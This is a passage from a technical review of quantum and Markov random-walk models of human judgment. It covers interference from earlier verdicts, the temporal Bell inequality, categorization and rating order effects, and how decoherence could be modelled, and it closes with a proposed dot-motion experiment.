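Yearsley and Pothos accept that a classical model with memory could reproduce their results, but argue that it would need two unusual features. First, the memory of a verdict would have to cancel the earlier evidence, not just count as extra evidence for innocence. In the 45-degree example, the first six pieces of evidence have a 15% chance of changing the verdict. After a verdict of "innocent", the last six must again have a 15% chance, as if the person had never seen the first six. Second, beliefs would have to be "sticky", so that a little evidence has disproportionately little effect on someone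 who is sure. Half of the evidence changes the verdict 15% of the time, while all of it together changes the verdict 50% of the time. Yearsley and Pothos wonder whether a model with both features would just redescribe the quantum one.

A Markov model with many levels can have both features. Suppose a person's support starts one unit on the innocent side of the midpoint, and the 12 pieces of evidence together move it one unit towards guilt on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. With a single verdict at the end, half of people say "innocent". If each verdict of "innocent" returns support to where it started, the share who say "innocent" every time is 58% with two verdicts, 76% with four and 99% with twelve. The stickiness needs no special assumption, because support has to move some distance before the verdict changes.

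The person in this example has a definite belief throughout. The example makes a strong assumption, that the person returns completely to the starting point, and a weaker pull would slow the change less. Yearsley and Pothos did not fit any model of this kind, so their results are evidence that giving a verdict affects later ones, but much weaker evidence that people had no definite belief beforehand. A useful follow-up would drop the written justifications and reminders for some participants. If commitment causes the slowing, the slowing should shrink for them, whereas the quantum model predicts slowing whenever a verdict settles the person's state.

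### The temporal Bell inequality

A different test uses answers at three times. A Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Suppose an experimenter asks which orientation a person sees at times 1 and 2 on some trials, at times 2 and 3 on others, and at times 1 and 3 on the rest. If p₁₂ is the probability that the answers at times 1 and 2 differ, and p₂₃ and p₁₃ are the corresponding probabilities for the other pairs, the temporal Bell inequality is

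p₁₂ + p₂₃ ≥ p₁₃

A person who always sees a definite orientation can see different orientations at times 1 and 3 only if the orientation changed between times 1 and 2 or between times 2 and 3. Every trial that adds to the right-hand side would therefore also add to the left.

The two-level quantum walk violates the inequality. The chance of a change is 0.25 over one interval and 0.75 over two intervals with no question in between, so the left-hand side is 0.50 and the right-hand side is 0.75. The matching Markov model satisfies the inequality because its chance of a change over two intervals is 0.375.

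According to *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, a violation would be a reason to believe that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are generally indeterminate. But as Busemeyer and colleagues point out, the inequality holds for Markov models only if the choice of question times does not change how the state moves. Suppose people with definite beliefs become attached to an answer for a while, so that their chance of switching drops from 0.25 to 0.10 in the interval after they give it. Then p₁₂ and p₂₃ are both 0.10. On trials without a question at time 2, the attachment wears off during the second interval, so p₁₃ is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 0.30. This is more than the sum of p₁₂ and p₂₃, which is 0.20, so the inequality fails without any superposition.

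A result that satisfies the inequality would not rule out a quantum process either. If we double the intervals in the quantum example, all three probabilities are 0.75 and the violation disappears. The physicists Harald Atmanspacher and Thomas Filk likewise found that their quantum model of the Necker cube violates the inequality only at specially selected times.

In their 2020 review, Busemeyer and colleagues describe the evidence from the Necker cube as preliminary, and their own test with moving dots was inconclusive. *Temporal Bell inequalities in cognition* applied the test to the Smith story in two experiments with about 400 people each, and spread the prosecution evidence over two days of an imaginary trial. The story invites people to commit to a verdict, so even a clear violation of the inequalities in such a task would not establish superposition unless researchers also showed that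 answering does not change how people treat later evidence.

### Naming a face before deciding how to act

Interference can also occur between two different kinds of question. In 2000, Townsend and colleagues introduced a task in which people categorize a face as friendly or hostile and then decide whether to act defensively. In a typical version, 60% of the narrow faces belong to the hostile group, and acting defensively is the right response to 70% of hostile faces. On some trials, people choose an action without first categorizing the face. Townsend and colleagues found that a quarter of their 138 participants acted significantly differently on those trials, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

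Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009), in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*, tested 26 people. After seeing a narrow face, participants called it friendly 19% of the time and then acted defensively on 43% of those trials. They called it hostile 81% of the time and then acted defensively on 64% of those trials. The overall rate was therefore

0.19 × 0.43 + 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.60

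When people did not have to name the group, the rate was 0.69. This is higher than even the 0.64 rate after they had called a face hostile, so no mixture of the two kinds of trial could produce it. For wide faces, which were mostly friendly, the rate was almost the same whether or not people had to name the group.

The effect shrank in larger samples. *Interference effects of categorization on decision making* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2016) reports three experiments with 721 people. In the first two experiments combined, naming the group lowered the rate of defensive action towards narrow faces by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3). For wide faces, the difference was 0.8 points and not significant. In the third experiment, the effect on narrow faces was 3 points when the right action was rewarded 60% of the time, but close to zero when it was rewarded 80% of the time.

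Practice may have affected the results, because the trials with naming came in earlier blocks than the comparison trials. With practice, people might act defensively towards narrow faces more often, since that is the better response. But practice should also have made them less defensive towards wide faces, and this did not happen.

A Markov model cannot produce the effect if naming the group leaves the later process unchanged. Wang and Busemeyer's quantum model produces it with a parameter that brings belief and action into agreement while the person decides, but only if the payoffs for the two kinds of error or success are unequal. The researchers set these payoffs to be equal for wide faces, which makes the predicted effect zero. They therefore built the difference between narrow and wide faces into the model after seeing that difference in 2009.

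The researchers fitted both models, each with five parameters, to the second experiment. The Markov model's typical error was 2.4 percentage points and the quantum model's was 6.1. When the researchers used the same parameter values to predict the third experiment, the quantum model did slightly better, with an error of 5.8 points compared with 6.8 for the Markov model.

That lead has little to do with interference. In a calculation from the published averages, the Markov model's squared error is about four times the quantum model's when the right action pays off 60% of the time, but the quantum model's is almost four times the Markov model's when it pays off 80% of the time. The Markov model failed in the 60% condition because it predicted that people would respond much more strongly to the lower payoff rate than they did. For narrow faces without naming, it predicted defensive action on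 53% of trials, but people acted defensively on 62%. A different assumption about how payoffs enter the Markov model might reverse the result. A later classical model, in which people reach a response by one of several discrete mental routes, can also produce the interference pattern.

### Ratings for oneself and for friends

The order of two questions can also affect the answers. Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements measured by rating scales*, asked 131 students to watch 12 public service announcements. After each one, the students rated on a nine-point scale how effective it was for themselves and for their friends. They rated the announcements as more effective for themselves than for their friends, by 0.50 points when the question about themselves came first and by 0.23 points when the question about their friends came first.

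The researchers fitted a quantum walk and a Markov model, each with 99 levels and five parameters, to the pairs of ratings in both orders. The quantum model fitted much better, with a G² of 839 against 1,190 for the Markov model. In a separate least-squares fit, the quantum model accounted for 90% of the variation and the Markov model for 54%. But the Markov model accounted for 92% when the researchers fitted it to either order alone.

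Both models start people near the middle of the scale, and the first evaluation has to spread them over all nine ratings. The second rating usually stays close to the first, and in both orders people gave the same rating twice on about 60% of trials. In the Markov model, one set of parameters for the "friends" process can't produce both the large spread needed when that question comes first and the small adjustment needed when it comes second.

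The quantum model avoids this conflict because it reverses the first evaluation before it applies the second. The fitted parameters for the two questions were similar, so the two steps nearly cancel and leave the second rating close to the first. Wang and Busemeyer think this return to a neutral viewpoint may explain the quantum model's advantage. They suggested giving the Markov model a partial return to its starting state, which would add one parameter, but did not test it. A classical model could also let the second question move support only by the difference between the two viewpoints.

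The comparison is therefore good evidence that people adjust an existing answer when they change perspective, but it does not test the effect of superposition separately. It also provides little evidence about how judgments develop over time, because the researchers did not vary the time between questions. Both models include processing time in their other parameters.

### Categories that are hard to put into words

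People can state the rule for a rule-based category, such as "all the lines longer than five centimetres". For an information-integration category, they have to combine several features in a way they can't easily describe. Epping and Busemeyer (2021), in *Comparing Markov and quantum random walk models of categorization decisions*, proposed that people report a definite belief they already hold about a rule-based category but construct their answer about an information-integration category.

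Participants learned to sort simple visual stimuli into two categories, S and K. They then rated, from 0 to 5, how likely a stimulus was to belong to one category and then to the other. The quantum walk clearly outperformed the Markov model for information-integration categories, and the order of the questions affected the ratings. For rule-based categories, the quantum walk's advantage was smaller and the order effects were not significant.

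This result is more interesting than a single win for either model, because Epping and Busemeyer had a psychological reason to expect the difference. But the quantum model still had a smaller advantage in the rule-based task, where one might expect the Markov model to do better if people really read out definite beliefs. An order effect that is significant in only one task also doesn't show that the tasks differ, unless the researchers test the difference directly. And people may be less certain about categories they can't describe, which would leave more room for an earlier answer to influence a later one in a classical model too.

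### Estimating probabilities

Many of the successes of quantum models have come from a different kind of problem, one that doesn't involve change over time. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of Linda that fit a feminist much better than a bank teller. They typically judged it more likely that she was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

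In a quantum model, each statement corresponds to a direction in space. Suppose a person's state lies 80 degrees from "bank teller" and 20 degrees from "feminist", and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. The probability of "bank teller" is cos² 80°, or 0.03. If the person considers "feminist" first and then "bank teller", the probability of both is cos² 20° × cos² 60°, or 0.22. The calculation uses the quantum rules for combining probabilities, but it does not use the Schrödinger equation or predict how a belief changes while someone weighs evidence.

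Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*, developed a broader model, the quantum sequential sampler. It combines Bayesian and quantum rules for the probability a person has in mind, and adds a process that turns this probability into the number they report. This process matters because people could make reporting errors even if the probabilities they had in mind followed the ordinary rules of probability.

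Huang and colleagues compared their model with the Bayesian Sampler, which they regard as the leading Bayesian account. Models like it attribute apparent fallacies to errors or biases in how people estimate ordinary probabilities. The comparison used a new experiment, which produced one of the largest datasets on probabilistic reasoning. The researchers also found that people systematically overestimated probabilities.

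In the quantum sequential sampler, quantum rules determine what the person considers probable, and a Markov process of sequential sampling produces the response. The two parts have separate functions, unlike in the open-system model, and the step that resembles evidence accumulation is classical. A good fit to probability estimates would therefore support the quantum rules for combining probabilities, but would not show that beliefs move like waves.

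## How should decoherence be modelled when beliefs are updated?

In the experiment with two confidence ratings, the quantum model predicted best when the dots were hard to judge, and the Markov model with drift variability predicted best when they were easy. Busemeyer and colleagues (2019) conjectured that belief might begin in a quantum state and then become classical at a speed that depends on the dot coherence, which would reconcile these results. They did not say whether higher coherence would speed up or slow down this change, but their results would require faster decoherence on easier trials. They left building such a model for future work.

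As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a model of decoherence in belief updating and fitted it to people's changing beliefs. The open-system models fitted so far describe preferences, response times and eye movements. *Lyapunov based Stochastic Stability of a Quantum Decision System for Human-Machine Interaction* (2022) comes close in that its open-system model takes a person's belief as an input. But it models the decision that follows, and it generates the choice probabilities from the equations instead of estimating them from human data.

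In *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions*, people repeatedly rated how reliable an AI system was, and some participants' ratings fluctuated at first and then steadied. An open-system model could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary learning about the AI. The follow-up, *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025), models ten levels of trust with a state vector, which cannot represent decoherence.

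The 2019 data give the conjecture mixed support. The quantum model predicted too few trials with two high ratings. If this error arose because the model left out decoherence, one might expect it to grow with the dot coherence. In the third condition, the shortfall rose from 7 percentage points at 2% coherence to 11 at 4% and 14 at 8%, but was only 2 at 16%.

### What sets the rate of decoherence?

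The two-level quantum walk shows what decoherence would do to the effect of a question. Suppose noise shrinks the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix at a constant rate g while the Hamiltonian keeps acting. An experimenter asks a question after time t₁ and asks again t₂ later. The master equation then gives an interference effect of

2σ² × exp(−g(t₁ + t₂)/2) × sin(Ωt₁) × sin(Ωt₂) / Ω², where Ω² = 4σ² − g²/4

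as long as g is less than 4σ. The table uses the same σ as before and puts the first question after one interval. Each figure is the chance of ending at level 2 without the first question, minus the chance with it.

| Delay after the question | 1 interval | 2 intervals | 4 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoherence | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| g = 0.5 per interval | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| g = 2 per interval | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

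With a constant decoherence rate, g is the same at every level of dot coherence. If the conjecture is right, trials with dots that are easier to judge correspond to lower rows of the table, so interference on those trials is smaller and fades sooner.

Even with a fixed mixing weight w, the row that applies depends on which matrix entries the model uses. If the open-system model uses only the off-diagonal entries of the Markov matrix K, coherence between two levels that are not at the ends of the scale decays at a rate of w(α + β), where α + β is the total rate of steps down and up. With 100 steps down and 150 steps up per second, and a weight of 0.5, the decay rate is 125 per second, and less than a tenth of the coherence is left after 0.02 seconds. If the model uses the transition matrix T(τ) instead, the rate is w per unit of the model's time. If it uses every entry of K, as in Epping and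 colleagues' version, this decay does not occur, so their weights near 0.9 do not measure how fast coherence fades.

In the first version, the rate at which coherence fades also depends on the step size, which was supposed to be a matter of convenience. Halving the step size makes steps about four times as frequent, so coherence fades about four times as fast. One solution is to let each random jump shift the whole wave by one level, coherence included, instead of having a separate jump for each pair of levels.

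To link decoherence to the evidence directly, a modeller can add dephasing, a kind of noise that shrinks the off-diagonal entries without moving any probability between levels. Asano and colleagues include terms of this kind in their 2026 paper. The simplest rule would be

g = g₀ + g₁ × (dot coherence)

where a positive g₁ expresses the conjecture.

Besides dephasing, the model needs Markov jumps that favour the correct side. With only dephasing and the Hamiltonian of the quantum walk, all 99 levels end up equally likely, however strong the evidence, and average confidence returns to 50. Researchers should also commit to a formula for g. If they estimate a separate rate at each level of dot coherence, the model can match almost any change in interference. With the formula above, they could fit the model at 2, 4 and 16% coherence and predict the results at 8%.

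### Decoherence caused by answering

Coherence might instead last until the person answers. In Yearsley's account of noisy measurement, an answer removes only part of the coherence, and it removes less when the error rate is higher. The interference effect therefore shrinks as errors increase. It is 56% of its full size at an error rate of 5%, and 20% at an error rate of 20%.

This could explain why a confidence rating disturbs later answers less than a choice does, if a rating is the noisier measurement. It explains the influence of dot coherence less well, because interference would be weaker on easy trials only if people answered more noisily on them, and there is no obvious reason why they would. The model also predicts no fading between answers, so the effect of a choice should keep changing direction as the delay grows, as in the top row of the table.

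Noisy answers could produce steady decoherence if people also answer silently. Suppose someone asks themselves "left or right?" at random moments, r times a second on average, and each silent answer multiplies the coherence between the left and right halves of the scale by k. If we ignore the Hamiltonian, the coherence averaged over trials shrinks as exp(−r(1 − k)t), as it does under dephasing at a constant rate. With two silent answers a second and an error rate of 5%, the dephasing rate r(1 − k) is 1.1 per second. If people answer silently more often when the dots are easy, this would give the conjecture a psychological mechanism. This is speculation, but it can be tested. If it is right, telling people to keep track of their current answer should reduce the effect of a later spoken choice.

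### Deciding as settling down

Asano, Basieva, Khrennikov and their co-workers have developed a different view of decoherence since 2011. They find the collapse of a "mental wave function" needlessly mysterious and instead describe a decision as a state that gradually stops changing. In *Quantum field inspired model of decision making* (2017), a person's belief settles as it interacts with the mental environment. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) points out that decoherence is usually a nuisance in quantum information theory, whereas in these models it produces the decision. The state reaches its final form only after an infinite time, so Asano and colleagues assume that a real person stops after about the time the state takes to relax.

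Whether all coherence disappears depends on the Hamiltonian. Asano and colleagues call a Hamiltonian passive if it is diagonal, which means that it commutes with the matrices that pick out the possible answers. If the Hamiltonian is passive and noise damps every off-diagonal entry of the density matrix, all of those entries fade to zero. But a passive Hamiltonian moves no probability between levels, so the level probabilities follow an ordinary Markov model from the start. Ratings therefore could not reveal the off-diagonal entries even before they faded, and an earlier question on the same scale would never change the later answers.

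An active Hamiltonian connects levels, as in the quantum walk. To see why some coherence then survives, suppose all the off-diagonal entries have just reached zero. The Hamiltonian immediately creates a new entry between levels n and m, at a rate of

−i × Hₙₘ × (pₘ − pₙ)

where pₙ and pₘ are the probabilities of the two levels. This is zero only if the levels are equally likely or the Hamiltonian does not connect them. Noise removes coherence in proportion to how much there is, so the two processes eventually balance. If the Hamiltonian connects only these two levels and its diagonal entries for them are equal, the size of the remaining entry is

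|Hₙₘ| × |pₙ − pₘ| / Γ

where Γ is the total rate at which noise damps it.

In a two-level belief model with 0.8 upward and 0.2 downward jumps per second, a Hamiltonian entry of 0.5 and no dephasing, the jumps damp the coherence at a rate of 0.5 per second. The chance of level 2 settles at 0.60 instead of the Markov value of 0.80, and the off-diagonal entries settle at a size of 0.2. If an experimenter then asks for the person's level and ignores the answer, the chance of level 2 rises to 0.68 about a second later, then returns to 0.60. If dephasing raises the damping to 5 per second, the chance settles at 0.75, the off-diagonal entries shrink to 0.05, and asking the question changes the chance of level 2 later by less than one percentage point.

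The claim that belief starts quantum and ends classical is therefore a reasonable approximation if noise is strong compared with the Hamiltonian. It would be exact if the Hamiltonian fell to zero, for instance because the person stopped thinking about the question.

An experimenter cannot detect this remaining coherence from the settled answers. Asano and colleagues show that, in their model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Hamiltonian changes the final probabilities exactly as adding 2H²/Γ to the jump rate in each direction would, so a Markov model with these higher rates would end at the same probabilities. To tell the models apart, the experimenter has to disturb the state with a question or observe it before it settles.

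The steady-state account suits people who decide in their own time better than people who answer on a signal. Someone who has to choose after half a second may be far from a steady state, so the account needs a further rule for how the signal produces an answer. The demand for a choice might start a burst of decoherence that a simple click does not. The prediction for later ratings would then be close to that of a noisy measurement.

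### A model fitted to eye movements

The main attempt to fit a model of this kind is the eye-tracking study by Rosner and colleagues. In their model, the Hamiltonian moves amplitude back and forth between "undecided" and both "yes" and "no", while two drifts carry probability from "undecided" to "yes" and to "no". The state starts at "undecided", and a fourth parameter stretches or compresses time. The model must reproduce the share of time a student spends looking at each side, in steps of a fifth of a second.

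Rosner and colleagues also checked whether the swings faded without using the model. They divided each decision into five periods and measured how sharply the student's attention was changing in each. The changes became smaller over time in five of the six combinations of story and decision stage. In most cases, they shrank quickly and then levelled off, a pattern that the model allows but does not specifically predict.

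A six-parameter version added drifts from "yes" and "no" back to "undecided". It outperformed the pair of straight lines in only 60 of 135 first decisions and 70 of 135 second decisions, far fewer than the four-parameter version. The drifts and oscillation rate in the simpler version also weakly predicted the students' choices, with a correlation of about 0.25.

The comparison with straight lines probably overstates the evidence. Rosner and colleagues smoothed the data before fitting, so each value included nine tenths of the value from a tenth of a second earlier. Neighbouring points therefore share much of their information, but BIC treats them as separate observations. Rosner and colleagues call their work exploratory and did not fit a rival classical model, so *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* goes too far in saying that the settling of the eye movements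 "matches perfectly" with the equation.

The four-parameter model also does not end in a classical state. A superposition with equal and opposite amplitudes on "yes" and "no" and none on "undecided" does not change, because both drifts act only from "undecided" and the amplitudes that the Hamiltonian sends there from "yes" and "no" cancel. Any other state gradually turns into this one, unless the Hamiltonian's coupling is zero or both drifts are zero. In the long run the model therefore gives "yes" and "no" equal chances, whichever drift is stronger, with off-diagonal entries as large as they can be.

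The equations thus conflict with the paper's general description, in which an open system gradually loses all its quantum character. The conflict may not have affected the fits much, since students decided after about 15 seconds and the model could still have been far from its final state by then. But a good fit to the swings would not show that coherence had disappeared.

Asano and colleagues suggest looking for beats in richer eye-tracking data, because they say the 2022 data are not detailed enough. Beats are oscillations that grow and shrink in size because two frequencies are close together. They regard beats as a sign of an active Hamiltonian when there are at least three states, but by their own method of counting frequencies, a classical process with five or more states can also produce them. On a 99-level scale, beats would be evidence against the usual Markov model, which moves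 one level at a time and whose probabilities never oscillate, but not against all classical models.

### Less interference without decoherence

Even a closed quantum model predicts less interference when the evidence is strong. Suppose that at the moment of a choice, the correct half of the scale has a total probability of p. The choice can then change the chance of any later answer by at most

√(p(1 − p))

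This limit is 0.50 if the two halves are equally likely, 0.30 if p is 90%, and 0.10 if p is 99%. Weak interference on easy trials is therefore not in itself evidence of decoherence.

The limit probably doesn't explain everything in the two-rating experiment. A rating in one of three groups has a similar limit, which we can calculate from the average first ratings after half a second. It falls only from 0.66 at 2% dot coherence to 0.52 at 16%, because 29% of the first ratings at 16% were still outside the high group. The actual interference can be far below the limit, and it depends on how the parts of the wave overlap later. Researchers would therefore need to compare the observed interference with the closed model's prediction at each level of dot coherence, and infer decoherence only where the observed interference is smaller.

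Random drift causes a different problem. In the quantum walk, the arrow at level j turns at a rate that includes μj/99. If μ differs from trial to trial, the angle between the arrows at two levels also differs, and their off-diagonal entry shrinks when we average over trials. If μ is normally distributed and we ignore movement between levels, the entry for two levels d apart shrinks by a factor of

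exp(−s²d²t²/2)

where s is the standard deviation of μ divided by 99. Dephasing at a constant rate gives exp(−gt) instead. The table compares the two for an s of 0.2 and a g of 1 per second.

| Share of coherence left after | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift, levels 10 apart | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Random drift, levels 20 apart | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
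| Constant dephasing, any two levels | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Random drift reduces coherence slowly at first and then quickly, and it affects distant levels much sooner than close ones. An s of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 20 in μ, compared with a μ of 300 in the earlier quantum walk example. Even so, the wave stays fully coherent on each trial.

Random variation in the number of drifting dots could make this kind of damping stronger on easy trials. In the two-rating experiment, that number had a standard deviation of about 1.2 at 2% dot coherence and 3.1 at 16%. If μ is proportional to the number of drifting dots, s is 2.6 times as large at 16%. If s is 0.1 at 2% dot coherence, 61% of the quantum coherence between levels ten apart is left after a second at 2%, but only 3% at 16%. We would expect this pattern from the 2019 conjecture, but here it involves no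 decoherence on any trial.

These figures are only a guide because amplitude moves between levels in the full model. A quantum walk with random drift, fitted to the ratings, should be the baseline for any test of decoherence.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment could begin with the same weak motion on every trial, for example 8 drifting dots out of 200 for half a second. A prompt would then tell the participant either to choose a direction or to click a specified button. Participants would not know beforehand which task they would get, so they could not prepare differently. The motion would continue in the same direction, with 4 drifting dots on some trials and 32 on others, until the participant rated their confidence after one of six delays between 0.05 and 4 seconds.

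All trials are identical up to the prompt, so the wave should be divided between left and right in the same way when people choose. The amount of amplitude removed by the choice therefore can't explain any difference between trials with weak and strong later motion. The later motion would still change the timing of the swings, so researchers would compare the results with the closed model's predictions.

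On half of the trials the computer would keep the number of drifting dots exactly fixed after the prompt. On the other half it would vary the number from trial to trial, by the same amount for weak and strong motion. The explanations make different predictions about the effect of choosing:

| Explanation | As the delay grows | With stronger later motion | With a fixed number of drifting dots |
|---|---|---|---|
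| Decoherence at a constant rate | Fades steadily | Fades at the same rate | Still fades |
| Decoherence that depends on the evidence | Fades steadily | Fades faster | Still fades |
| Noisy answers only | Swings without fading | No fading | No fading |
| Settling with an active Hamiltonian | Fades to a small remainder | Depends on the jump rates | Still fades |
| Closed quantum model with random drift | Fades slowly, then quickly | Fades at the same rate | Fades much less |
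| Classical loss of sensitivity to later evidence | Grows as evidence arrives | Larger | About the same |

Varying the number of dots would weaken interference in every quantum model. But the computer records the number on each trial, so researchers could group trials with the same number. Interference should reappear within these groups if random drift weakened it, but not if dephasing did. Even with random drift, interference might not recover fully, because attention also changes from trial to trial.

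On a further set of trials, the dots could disappear after the prompt, which would also test the classical explanation. If decoherence depends on the evidence, it should be slowest on these trials. *A Quantum-Analogue Formalism for Modeling Supraliminal Information Processing* (2026) cites research in which people changed their minds without new evidence after the decision, so participants may well keep thinking while the screen is blank.

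Researchers could estimate the parameters from the click trials and then use them to predict the choice trials. On click trials, decoherence makes the swings in the ratings fade, and the decoherence rate estimated from those trials must also predict how quickly the effect of choosing fades.

The experiment would need about 75,000 trials, even without the blank screens. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in how often people give high ratings, researchers would need about 1,570 trials in each condition. Two kinds of response, six delays, two strengths of motion and two ways of setting the number of dots make 48 conditions. Completing all the trials would take 28 people if each did as many as the participants in the 2015 experiment on choice and confidence. Comparing how quickly two effects fade would take more trials. Using three delays instead of six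 would halve the number of trials, but three points might not be enough to tell a steady exponential decline from one that starts slowly and then speeds up.
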